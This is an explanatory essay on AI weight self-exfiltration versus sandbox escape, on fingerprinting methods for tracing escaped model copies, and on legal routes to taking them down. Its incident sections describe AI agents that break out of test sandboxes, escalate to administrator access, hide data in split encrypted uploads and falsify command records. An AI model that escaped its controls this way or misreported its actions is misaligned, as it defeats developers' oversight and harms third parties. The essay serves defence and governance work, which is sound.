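# Tracing Escaped AI Copies and Preventing Their Escape: What Each Is Worth

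## Weights, copies and what counts as an escape

A large language model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training. Anyone who has the weights, fairly standard software and enough suitable processors can run the model without the permission or knowledge of the company that trained it. The developers of the most capable models therefore mostly keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the network.

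An AI system that can operate computers might copy its own weights to a machine outside its developer's control. Such a weight escape, which researchers often call self-exfiltration, would leave an escaped copy, running or merely stored, that the developer could not switch off. A developer can prepare for this through prevention and tracing. Prevention means keeping the weights from leaving, for example by limiting how much data can flow out of the servers that hold them. Tracing means recognising an escaped copy, finding where it runs and linking it to its origin. It relies on a fingerprint, a natural or planted property that lets an investigator tell that one model is a copy or derivative of another. Tracing would work the same way on a copy stolen by a spy or a disloyal employee.

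The value of tracing escaped AI copies or preventing their escape depends on what has left. News coverage in 2026 used "escape" for several different events, and nobody has publicly shown that weights moved in any of them.

### Where the weights sit

Running a trained model is called inference. Processors combine input text with the model's weights to produce new text. Because the model itself only produces text, a developer who wants an agent adds a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that repeatedly calls the model and carries out the actions specified in its output.

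In *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, describes where these pieces normally run. An inference server holds the weights and answers requests for text. A scaffold server runs the harness and keeps the agent's memory of the task. An execution server runs the code the agent writes inside a sandbox, which is meant to isolate that code from everything else.

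The user gives a task to the scaffold server, which assembles the instructions and background and sends them to the inference server. The inference server returns text in a fixed format, such as a shell command. Before acting on the command, the harness can have a second, more trusted model check whether it looks safe, and discard it or refer it to a human if it does not. Otherwise the harness sends the command to the execution server and adds the output to the agent's context, and the loop starts again. The weights are never on the machine that runs the agent's code. Redwood Research gives the example of a Claude agent on a laptop. Inference happens in Anthropic's data centre, so the agent would have to hack into it to get the weights, with no advantage over any other outsider.

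Companies have practical reasons for this separation even if they aren't being careful. A shared inference service can batch requests from many users, which makes better use of expensive processors than running a separate model on each machine, and it gives the company one place to attach monitoring. But people who run small agents often put the harness and the execution environment on one computer. Sakana AI did this with a system that then edited its own code to give itself more time to run. A more serious exception is that some research probably requires weights on the execution server itself. An agent working there could steal the weights just by copying a file, if it had a connection with enough capacity and somewhere to send it.

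If the weights stay on the inference server, an agent has to attack that server over the network or get the company's own systems to send the weights out. Redwood Research thinks the second route is probably the best one available without help from employees, in a company where AI systems already do most of the work. An inference server doesn't need to open outgoing connections, so a developer can forbid them, but altered code might still pass the weights to the scaffold server, and from there to the internet.

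### A harness that leaves without its weights

In a sandbox escape, an agent reaches systems outside its permitted environment while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The best-documented case began in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A weight escape happens only when the weights reach a computer that the developer does not control.

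The distinction is harder to apply when an agent copies only its harness, a modest amount of ordinary code plus its notes, to a rented server, along with stolen credentials for the developer's inference service. The harness starts up there and calls the model as before. From outside, this looks like an escaped AI system. It keeps its memory and can launch further instances, all without the developer's approval. But the model itself still runs on the developer's processors, so a search for copied weights would find nothing.

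This is a sandbox escape by the definitions above, and that classification is useful because it points to the remedy. The developer can stop the outside harness by revoking the credentials or shutting down the model, and it has the traffic in its own logs. Redwood Research discusses a similar case, an unauthorised harness on the company's own execution machine, and judges it easier to prevent than one that runs the weights itself, since basic monitoring of the inference server should catch blatant queries. Expiring credentials also help. Red Hat's (2026) blueprint for running agents on cloud platforms gives each agent a verifiable, short-lived credential instead of a fixed key, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one.

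A thief who can create new credentials is harder to limit. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, agents in one test run recovered a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator credentials for an internal software repository. They didn't need to keep a hidden program running there because they could log in again. The repository did not serve models, so this was not the harness case, but using the same technique on an inference service would come close to it.

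The developer's off switch also works only while the harness depends on the developer's model. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reported that the testing lab Irregular had observed agents switching their underlying model unprompted. A harness on an outside server might likewise switch to a freely downloadable model and keep its notes and stolen passwords. The original developer could then neither cut it off nor recognise it by a fingerprint of the developer's own weights, even though no weights had escaped.

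### From attempt to harm

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes unauthorised deployments inside a developer's data centre from those in which exfiltrated weights run on outside hardware, where further training can strip out the model's safety behaviour. The outside variety would unfold in roughly this order:

1. Attempt: an agent looks for the weights, a route out and a place to put them.
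2. Crossing the boundary: the weights arrive on a computer the developer does not control.
3. First run elsewhere: the agent, or a person helping it, loads them onto processors and starts inference.
4. Spread: further copies appear on other machines, possibly in altered form.
5. Harm: a copy breaks into systems, steals money or does whatever else made the escape worth fearing.

Prevention acts on the first two steps. An alarm at the boundary acts on the second and is most useful if it interrupts the transfer. Even from a late alarm, the developer learns that a copy exists and roughly when it left. Tracing can start only once a copy is outside, and in practice it mostly starts from the third step on, because a copy that is only stored doesn't answer questions or attack anyone. The steps don't always happen in this order. Harm can come before spread, and the events of 2026 harmed other companies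 without any known weight escape.

In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the public internet in the early hours of 8 July, but the alert that began the company's response came eleven days later, on 19 July. If weights had gone out on 8 July, the copy would have had those eleven days to run and spread before anyone knew to look for it. There had been earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and the on-call staff advised that the test run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software repository, and they rebuilt it. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and claims that the present system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

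### What the public record shows

AI agents have already escaped from sandboxes. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet by exploiting an unknown flaw in the software repository that OpenAI had provided for installing packages. They then found other people's Hugging Face credentials on the open web. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and obtained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters.

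Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another, earlier incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model, told to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had left its test environment and compromised real organisations, according to McKerchar's account for the security company Sophos. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the OpenAI and Anthropic cases under the headline "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". The headline fairly describes sandbox escapes, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the models themselves had got away.

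As of early October 2026, no public source confirms a weight escape. Transformer treats a model copying itself to an outside server as a further step that might follow a sandbox escape. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 9 October 2026) says that breaking in and breaking out have happened, while full escape remains hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

People disagreed almost at once about whether model weights had left the server in the Hugging Face incident. A newsletter post of July 2026, *…but have the weights left the server?*, demanded that OpenAI show that no copy was running on someone else's computer, and that developers be required to show this after every sandbox escape. Its author did not think a copy was likely, but objected that OpenAI had missed the original escape for days and that outsiders could only assume the weights had not left. Others replied that this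 was a good assumption, because agents under test run their code on one set of machines and the weights are kept on another, better-guarded set. They argued that an agent moving between the two would set off many more alarms than one that escaped through a package repository.

The reply is persuasive for the break-in at Hugging Face, because no step in the chain OpenAI describes passes through a machine that served the model. It fits the events of 19 July less well. That day, agents in OpenAI's research environment used a recently published Linux flaw to break out of a container onto the machine beneath it, moved on through connected systems, became administrators of a computing cluster and read 956 stored secrets. This partly supports sceptics of a weight escape, because unusual activity raised an alert the same day and responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later.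 But the agents also made the kind of sideways movement that was improbable according to the reply.

The weights were also stored outside the inference servers. Afterwards OpenAI moved the saved versions of the model concerned into restricted storage and removed the available copies from what it calls their "original research locations". It does not say whether the agents could have reached those locations or whether any weights left. On this point, its first public statement, OpenAI (2026), adds only that the company had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model. Probably no weights left. But the demand was for evidence, and the usual layout of servers provides little evidence once agents have been administrators on some of them.

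### Why an empty search proves little

If a search finds no escaped copy, how reassuring that is depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Let *d* be that chance, and let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a copy exists. After an empty search, the probability is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). For illustration, if *p* is 2 percent, a search with a 90 percent chance of finding an existing copy lowers the probability to about 0.2 percent, while one with a 10 percent chance lowers it only to about 1.8 percent.

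The value of *d* is probably small for a search of the outside world, because nobody can inspect every computer that might hold a copy, and a stored copy need not look like a model. At Hugging Face, the agents encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. Weights are much larger, but encrypting and splitting them would hide them just as well until someone put the pieces together.

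A search of the developer's own records could do much better, if the records are complete and the agents could not alter them. The July incident gives reason to doubt both conditions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the evaluation nonprofit's staff and one person from Redwood Research, draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts. In about 7 percent of them, agents had falsified part of the record to show a different command from the one they had run. These were small and obvious tests, and the investigators found no case in which agents had rewritten logs after the fact, but they could not rule it out. They also had to rely on AI agents for most of the reading, and they describe those agents' work as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which is the part of the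 incident that bears most directly on the weights. OpenAI lists credentials for its security monitoring tool among the secrets that agents read on 19 July, but does not report that the agents used them to interfere with the tool.

An escaped copy running quietly on someone else's server would be harder to find than things developers have already overlooked. The earliest of the three Anthropic compromises dates from April, but the company found it only in its review in late July. OpenAI staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all workloads using the family of models involved. Six days later they found another version from the same family and shut that down too. It had been carrying little traffic, but it was inside the company's own systems during an investigation that was looking for such things.

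A record of what left the developer's systems would be better evidence than a search for where it went. If a developer could show, from logs on systems the agents never controlled, that the total outgoing traffic over the period was smaller than the weights, then no complete copy left over the network. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. To check a claim about outgoing traffic, they would also need the storage and network logs. OpenAI has not published such a traffic figure in either of its accounts.

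## What a model fingerprint can identify, and the access it needs

Traffic logs might show that something the size of the weights left a developer's servers, but an investigator needs a fingerprint to identify a model found running somewhere else.

Every fingerprint test scores a suspect model against a reference that the developer has kept, and the investigator declares a match if the score passes a threshold. A match is evidence that the suspect derives from the reference model, but not that it escaped, because a licensed deployment, a stolen file and an escaped copy of the same weights would all score alike.

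The tests differ mainly in the access they need to the suspect model. *Stemma* (2026), which proposes one of the newer tests, follows the usual division into white-box methods, which use a model's weights or internal values, and black-box methods, which use only its answers to chosen queries. Answers are easier to get, but it is harder to build a reliable test from them. A few methods fall in between and use the probabilities behind the answers.

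Researchers developed most of these methods for copyright disputes, where the suspect model is often a product that anyone can query. An escaped copy might run behind a harness that accepts no input from outsiders, so investigators would lose most of the access the tests assume.

| Fingerprint | What the examiner needs | Planted in advance? | What a copy with no outside users exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
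| Statistics of the weight matrices | The weights | No | Nothing until someone obtains the files |
| Patterns of internal activity | The weights, or control of the machine running them | No | Nothing until someone obtains the files or the machine |
| Memorised text | The probabilities the model assigns to chosen texts | Yes | Nothing, since outsiders cannot submit texts |
| Responses to secret prompts | Answers to chosen prompts | Yes | Replies, but only if it corresponds with outsiders |

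A copy that writes to people, for instance to hire or defraud them, has to read their replies, so an investigator could put a secret prompt in a reply. Whether the investigator received the planted response intact would depend on the harness.

A watermark in the generated text would help investigators trace an escaped copy only if the copy still produced it. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) note in *SELF* that many such schemes leave the weights unchanged and alter how the surrounding software picks each word. If only the weights were copied, the copy's text would not carry that kind of watermark.

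### Statistics of the weight matrices

A language model is made of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block with four large weight matrices, called query, key, value and output, which control what information the model takes from earlier words when it processes a new one.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compare two models using the standard deviation of the numbers in each of these matrices. They calculate it for the query matrix in every layer, which gives a sequence with one value per layer, and do the same for the other three matrices. They then rescale each of the four sequences to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that only its shape across the layers counts, and correlate it with the corresponding sequence from the other model. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its sequences by interpolation.

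Across twelve models from several families, most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Known derivatives had almost the same curves as their parents. These included Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B, two community models built on Qwen2.5-7B, and a Qwen model that its developers converted into a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each word.

The paper gives no detection or false-positive rates. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so a high correlation need not mean that anyone copied one model from another. This weakens the paper's main application, an accusation that a Huawei model derives from a Qwen model, which rests on an average correlation of 0.927. The authors, who publish as the "Honest AGI Community", do not guarantee that the method works on models with fewer than one billion parameters, though this limit would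 hardly matter for a frontier model.

*SELF* addresses a weakness of simpler comparisons: quite different sets of weights can make up what is in effect the same model. Zhang and colleagues look for quantities that stay constant across some of those equivalent versions. For each of the first eight layers, the examiner uses the query matrix *Q* and the key matrix *K* to compute the products *QKᵀ* and *QᵀK*. The examiner then takes the 256 largest singular values of the first product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the second, and rescales each list to unit length. Both kinds of value describe how strongly a matrix scales space along particular directions. The eight layers together give 4,096 numbers per model. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers, and a distance below 24 counts as a match.

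Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B. Public derivatives of the two lay at distances below 21. These included fine-tuned versions, pruned versions with some weights removed, and quantised versions that store weights at lower precision. Ten independently trained models all lay above 34. The margin was smaller in a further comparison, where one heavily pruned derivative lay at 23.3.

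Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial on LeafBench, a public collection of models with known ancestry. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which tests a different method on LeafBench, counts 149 instances derived from seven base models by fine-tuning, merging, distillation, changed system prompts and other means. Zhang and colleagues used 65, probably because changing the system prompt doesn't change the weights. *SELF* classified 99.6 percent of cases correctly and detected 97.9 percent of derivatives at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The 99.6 percent is slightly inflated because they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on this same benchmark, but every threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99 percent. The main failure was a merged model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama.

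An investigator cannot tell from a score alone how often an unrelated model would score as high by chance. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate that probability. Their null hypothesis is that the two models began training from independent random weights. They generate *T* rearranged versions of one model which, under assumptions that ordinary training mostly satisfies, were just as likely to come out of training as the original. If the models are unrelated, the original should resemble the suspect model no more than the rearranged versions do. If it resembles the suspect model more than all *T* of them do, the p-value, the probability of so extreme a result for unrelated models, is 1/(*T* + 1). They also derive statistics with a known distribution, which give much smaller p-values without requiring many more rearranged versions.

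Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models of the Llama 2 design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the derivatives had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the number used in Llama 2's original training.

### Patterns of internal activity

When a model processes text, each layer passes thousands of numbers on to the next. An examiner who can record these numbers can compare what happens inside two models as they read the same passage, even if the models differ in size or design. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, borrow their method from brain imaging:

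1. Run the same passages through both models and record the output of a layer. The experiments used ten samples from a standard dataset.
2. In each model, use independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, to find 64 groups of units that tend to become active together.
3. Average each group's activity at every token, which gives a curve along the passage.
4. Compute the rank correlation between every curve from one model and every curve from the other, and average over the passages. The highest of the 4,096 results is the score.

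Liu and colleagues treat correlations above 0.5 as strong. Their scores were as follows.

| Models compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with its official chat version | 0.95–0.96 |
| Llama2-7B-chat and other Llama 2 derivatives, fine-tuned on up to 700 billion tokens | 0.60–0.96 |
| Two models, each with a version missing half its parameters | 0.50–0.97 |
| A merged model and its three parents | 0.84–0.96 |
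| Other sizes or generations from the same family (Qwen models; ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3) | 0.46–0.58 |
| ChatGLM2 and GLM4, a later generation with a new architecture and training method | 0.29 |
| Llama2-7B-chat and models of the same design that others trained from scratch | 0.21–0.30 |
| Models from different families | 0.17–0.38 |

The method separates model families well, but its scores for models in the same family overlap with its scores for derivatives. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.58 against the older Qwen1.5-7B, while one pruned copy of Llama2-7B-chat scored only 0.50 against its original. Liu and colleagues regard the family resemblance as a correct result, and in a copyright dispute it may be. It would be less useful to an investigator who needs to know whether a suspect model is a new, unreleased one or an older one already on sale. The paper reports no detection or false-positive rate.

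Tests of internal activity also depend on the passages the examiner picks. Zhang and colleagues found that an older method, REEF, gave unrelated models similarity scores of around 0.2 on one set of questions and as high as 0.68 on another. They also searched for an input that would make two unrelated models look alike under a different method, which combines weights with chosen inputs, and raised the similarity from 28 to 95 percent. An accuser who chooses the inputs can therefore manufacture a match, so the parties would have to agree on the inputs beforehand. *SELF* avoids this problem because it uses no inputs.

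In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a newer activity fingerprint that records how a model's internal values change from layer to layer. They report that it survives fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation, merging and attacks tailored to it. It takes up less than 0.3 mebibytes, so a developer could give it to an outside examiner without handing over the weights.

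It is unclear how far these results apply to the models whose escape would matter most. The LeafBench models in the *SELF* trial were text models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that white-box methods built for text models did much worse at identifying models that also handle other input, such as images.

### Memorised text and output probabilities

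A developer can have a model memorise something in advance, so that an examiner can test for it later without the weights. Xu, Han and Xing (2025) do this in *EverTracer* with ordinary news articles, so that the planted material doesn't look odd. They fine-tune the model on 100 texts and a separate reference model on 1,000 similar ones.

To check a suspect, the examiner takes each of the 100 texts and makes altered versions of it by replacing about 30 percent of the tokens with similar ones. A model that has memorised a text assigns the exact wording a distinctly higher probability than it assigns the altered versions. The examiner measures this as

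gap(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average log *p*(altered versions of *x*)

and subtracts the gap that the reference model shows for the same text. This corrects for phrases that are common anyway. If the remaining difference is large enough, the examiner counts the text as memorised. None of this requires the weights, but the suspect has to report the probability of each token in a text of the examiner's choosing. A service that returns only finished answers does not provide this.

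Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5 percent of texts outside the planted set would count as memorised. The test then recognised 97 to 100 percent of the planted texts in unmodified copies of Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Results varied widely after further fine-tuning on three public datasets. When the planted texts came from XSum, a news collection, the test still recognised 82 to 98 percent in eleven of twelve cases and 15 percent in the other. When they came from AG News, another news collection, it recognised 18 to 90 percent. Pruning Llama-2-7B lowered the rate to between 13 and 72 percent, depending on the method. Merging weakened the signal less, and it remained even when the marked model made up only a tenth of the mixture.

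The low figures may be more useful than they look, because the 5 percent limit applies to single texts, not whole models. If an unmarked model had an independent 5 percent chance of triggering the test on each of 100 texts, it would trigger it on 18 or more only about twice in a million trials. Real texts are unlikely to be fully independent, though, so only a trial on many unmarked models could establish how often the test wrongly flags one.

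### Secret prompts

According to *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), most fingerprints that can be checked from a model's answers alone use secret pairs of prompts and responses. Before release, the developer trains the model to give a fixed response to each of a few prompts that ordinary users would never type. The examiner later sends these prompts to the suspect model and counts how many produce the planted response.

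Such pairs work almost perfectly in an untouched copy, but often stop working after further training, even when that training isn't meant to remove them. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested two well-known methods on three marked models, each fine-tuned on three public datasets. On Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, the success rate of both methods fell to 0 percent every time. On Qwen2.5-7B, one method kept between 12.5 and 87.5 percent of its responses and the other at most 10 percent. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) adds that pruning, quantisation, merging or a changed system prompt can also weaken this type of fingerprint.

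*KinGuard* replaces the fixed responses with invented knowledge. The developer trains the model on more than 300 stories about two fictional families. The examiner gives the suspect model the first half of a story and measures how closely its continuation overlaps with the story's second half. The score is the probability that the overlap is greater for a planted story than for an unrelated control text. After the same rounds of fine-tuning, the score was 62 to 98 percent for Llama2-7B, 73 to 81 percent for Llama3-8B and 92 to 100 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

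These results are on a different scale from the 0 percent, so the gap between them overstates the improvement. Guessing would score 50 percent here, and an unmarked Llama2-7B scored 55 percent, so the lowest result, 62 percent, is weak evidence. *The Shape of Ownership* instead plants recurring patterns in the conclusions a model reaches on ordinary questions, then pools the evidence from many answers.

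A developer has to plant any such mark in every version of the model that might leave. At the time of the July 2026 incident, OpenAI kept saved versions of an unreleased model in its research systems, and a version saved before the mark was planted would not carry it. With natural fingerprints, the developer can compute the reference after a model leaves, if it has kept a copy of that version.

### Ordinary changes and deliberate removal

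People fine-tune, prune and merge models to make them cheaper or better at some task. A fingerprint that survives ordinary fine-tuning may still fail if someone deliberately tries to remove it to conceal where the model came from.

Zhu and colleagues' exact tests still work after fine-tuning on hundreds of billions of tokens, but not if someone deliberately disguises the weights afterwards. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that withstood the disguises they tried and also works across different architectures. On 141 pairs of unrelated models, its output behaved much as a p-value should, but there is no proof that it always will. They also found ways to evade an earlier weight-based method that its inventors had shown to withstand simple disguises.

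Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew everything about *SELF* and trained Llama2-7B directly against its own fingerprint. The distance stayed below 17, well within the range of a match, even after the model's language ability had badly deteriorated. This is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks that the method's inventors thought to try. There is less evidence about fingerprints based on memorised text. Xu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically studied deliberate attempts to erase memorised content to escape a fingerprint.

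Most favourable results for fingerprinting methods come from the people who proposed them, and later papers often find failures in earlier methods. It seems sensible to treat claims of robustness as provisional, especially against an escaped copy that can read the same papers. This uncertainty mostly affects negative results, because a suspect model that fails to match may still be a copy whose fingerprint was deliberately removed. The uncertainty gives much less reason to distrust a match.

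### Models that the copy trains

An escaped copy might also train a successor, and whether the successor would match the original's fingerprint depends on how the copy made it. A successor that starts from the copied weights is a derivative like any other, and the evidence that fingerprints can identify derivatives is fairly good, even when the design changes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Solar-10.7B, which its developers made by adding layers to Mistral-7B and training further, scored 0.57 against its parent, though that is no higher than the scores between some members of the same family.

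A fingerprint can miss a successor that starts from fresh random weights and learns from the copy's outputs, a method called distillation. Zhu and colleagues define such a model as independent of its teacher. Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem with FuseLLM-7B, which started from the weights of Llama2-7B and also learned from the outputs of two other models. Its distance from Llama2-7B was 0.44, but its distances from the other two were 56.5 and 44.6, above the limit of 24. They state that a negative result does not rule out descent by distillation.

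*SELF* matched three of DeepSeek's distilled models to the Qwen and Llama models whose weights they had started from, with distances below 5. The comparison did not test for any trace of the teacher model, so these matches do not show that the method can detect distillation.

A planted behaviour might pass from teacher to student, since the student imitates the teacher's answers, but Zhang and colleagues list whether such marks survive distillation as an open question. Training from random weights is far more expensive than continuing from existing ones, so a copy with limited means would more likely produce a successor that a weight-based test can identify.

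### One escaped copy among a million deployments

Even an accurate test gives mostly false matches when the target is very rare. Suppose one million model deployments are running on rented computers and only one is the escaped copy. An examiner tests them all with a method that always recognises the true copy and wrongly matches one in 10,000 unrelated models. The test produces one correct match and about 100 false ones, so each match has about a 1 percent chance of being correct.

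In general, if a fraction π of deployments are escaped copies, the test detects a fraction *d* of them, and it wrongly matches a fraction *f* of the rest, then the share of matches that are correct is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

The example already assumes a perfect *d*, so making a match more reliable depends on lowering *f*. A match would be as likely to be right as wrong only if *f* fell to one in a million. *SELF* detected 97.9 percent of derivatives at a 1 percent false-positive rate. With that false-positive rate, the same search would yield about 10,000 false matches, and roughly one match in 10,000 would be correct.

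Published tests are too small to establish the error rates that such a search needs. To show with 95 percent confidence that a method errs less than once in 10,000 times, researchers would have to compare about 30,000 pairs of unrelated models without a mistake. Zhu and colleagues had 141 such pairs. Their exact p-values partly solve this problem, because the false-positive rate follows from a proof rather than a count of errors. An examiner who accepted only p-values below one in 100 million could expect 0.01 false matches in a search of a million models. But the examiner would need the weights of all those models, and would miss a copy that someone had deliberately disguised.

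The calculation also leaves out correct matches to legitimate copies. If the developer licenses the model to other companies, every licensed deployment matches, so the examiner needs a complete list of them to recognise an unauthorised copy.

A search with 100 false alarms is still useful because it narrows a million candidates to about 101. If a second test had the same error rate and its errors were independent of the first test's, the expected number of false matches would fall to about 0.01, and a deployment that matched on both would be the copy about 99 percent of the time. Two tests that both use the attention weights may well make the same errors, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

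Other evidence can narrow the search before anyone uses a fingerprint. If payment records or the source of an attack point to 100 machines, one of which holds the copy, a match at the same error rate of one in 10,000 is right about 99 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues envision a similar sequence for *SELF*, in which tests of a model's answers raise the initial suspicion and a trusted examiner then gets temporary access to the weights of both models. Whether anyone could do the same with a copy on a rented server depends on what compute providers are allowed to inspect.

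## Legal takedown of known copies

A fingerprint match gives a developer a reason to want a copy removed. To get it removed, the developer must also know which computer holds it and have legal grounds for the demand, and the host must comply.

An outsider can't open files on a rented server to check for a match without help from the host or a court, so the developer might have to base its first request on other evidence and use the fingerprint only to confirm it. An ordinary checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, identifies unaltered weights just as well, so the fingerprint is needed only for copies that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise changed.

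### Copyright

The fastest route in the United States is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets a copyright owner demand removal without going to court. According to *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026), the sender of a valid notice must identify the work, the infringing material and its location, state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and certify under penalty of perjury that the information is accurate and that the owner has authorised the notice. A host that acts quickly keeps its protection from liability for what its users store, so it has little reason to examine the claim closely. GitHub received only 2,661 notices in 2025, but they affected 47,288 repositories (project folders), or about 18 per notice, according to figures in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026).

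Model weights may not be subject to copyright at all. US copyright requires a human author, and an automated training process produces the weights. The US chapter of Chambers' legal guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), written by the law firm Sidley Austin, describes weights as unlikely to qualify and notes that no US decision had squarely established copyright in them by mid-2026. Henderson and Lemley (2024) add in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a court could also deny protection by regarding weights as purely functional, more like a procedure than a piece of writing.

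*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) instead treats weights as a compressed copy of the training texts or a work derived from them. This would give the texts' authors a claim, but not necessarily the developer. To protect the developer's investment, the paper suggests a *sui generis* right, a separate kind of protection that doesn't depend on authorship. European law has such a right for databases and American law does not, so a developer might do better against a European host if a court accepted that the right covers weights.

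A legal takedown would be easier if the escaped copy had taken its harness along, because copyright can protect code written by people. But the claim would cover only the harness, and a capable copy could write a new one.

In an infringement case, the developer would have to show that it owns a valid copyright and that the other side copied protected material. A match on the weights would be strong evidence of copying, but it wouldn't show that the weights are protected, which is the point most in doubt. American copyright law generally doesn't cover copying that happens entirely abroad.

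### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law fits weights better. It covers information that is valuable because others don't have it, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Chambers lists weights as a possible trade secret and describes trade secrets and contracts as their main protection in practice.

A fingerprint would also be more useful here. The law allows rivals to develop the same thing independently or to reverse-engineer it, so someone who holds a suspiciously similar model can claim to have built it. A match on the weights would be hard to reconcile with that claim. However, a weight-based test would probably miss a model distilled from the original's answers, and the model's maker could argue that distillation is a form of reverse engineering.

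The match would not show how the holder got the weights. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) explains that the federal statute requires either improper acquisition, or disclosure or use by someone who knows that the information was improperly acquired. A company that unknowingly rents a server to an escaped copy has done neither. A letter describing the match might give it the required knowledge, and doing nothing would then be a legal risk. It is less clear whether merely renting out the server would count as use.

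Courts would probably examine the developer's own security too. The Innovation Attorney expects them to hold it against Anthropic that it leaked its source code twice in fourteen months. A developer whose agents had repeatedly become administrators of its systems would face similar questions, although an escape through an unknown software flaw looks more like a burglary than a publication. The claim is strongest while there are few copies, because courts have refused to ban the use of information that has spread so widely that it is no longer secret.

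Trade-secret law has no equivalent of the DMCA notice, so if a host refuses to remove a copy, the developer has to go to court. In extraordinary circumstances, the federal statute lets a judge order a seizure without first warning the holder. That would be valuable against a copy that could move itself elsewhere if warned.

### Computer crime

The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. If a copy broke into a machine, the owner is a victim and will usually be willing to remove it without a legal demand. If the copy, or a person helping it, rented the machine and pays the bills, its presence there is not unauthorised access. The Innovation Attorney rules out the statute for the Claude Code leak on similar grounds, since people downloaded the code from a public registry. Henderson and Lemley also expect the statute to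 offer developers limited recourse, though they are discussing customers who break a model's terms of use.

A copy that steals money or attacks other companies gives the police grounds to seize its servers, whichever model it runs on. The fingerprint would matter more for another server that holds the same model but has done nothing visible yet, because a match could link it to the first copy's servers and help justify a warrant.

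The remaining case is a copy that pays its hosting bills and commits no obvious crime. The host could still close the account under its terms of service, but it would lose a paying customer on the basis of another company's claim. Whether the law should require hosts to do more is part of the broader question of compute providers' duties.

### Three takedowns and withdrawals

No one has yet had to remove an escaped AI copy, so the closest precedents are cases where people spread something an AI company wanted back.

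In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered only to approved researchers, were circulating online. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) claimed exclusive rights in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove one named repository. The agent who wrote the notice had reviewed a sample of the repository's forks, which are copies made by other users, and believed that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original. Because the repository and its forks formed a network of more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them.

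Meta got this result without proving that weights can be copyrighted, so a doubtful legal claim may be enough when the host would rather comply than argue. But the 403 repositories did not necessarily all contain the model, since the notice also covered material that only helped people download it. And a notice to GitHub could not remove weights that people had already saved on their own computers.

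Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that it could effectively never be removed from the internet. This case is better evidence about how fast copies spread than about takedown law, because Microsoft had invited people to download the model. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence may have no legal grounds for getting them back. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0, a widely used licence, does not allow limits on use to be added later. Someone who received an escaped copy would not have the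 developer's permission to use it.

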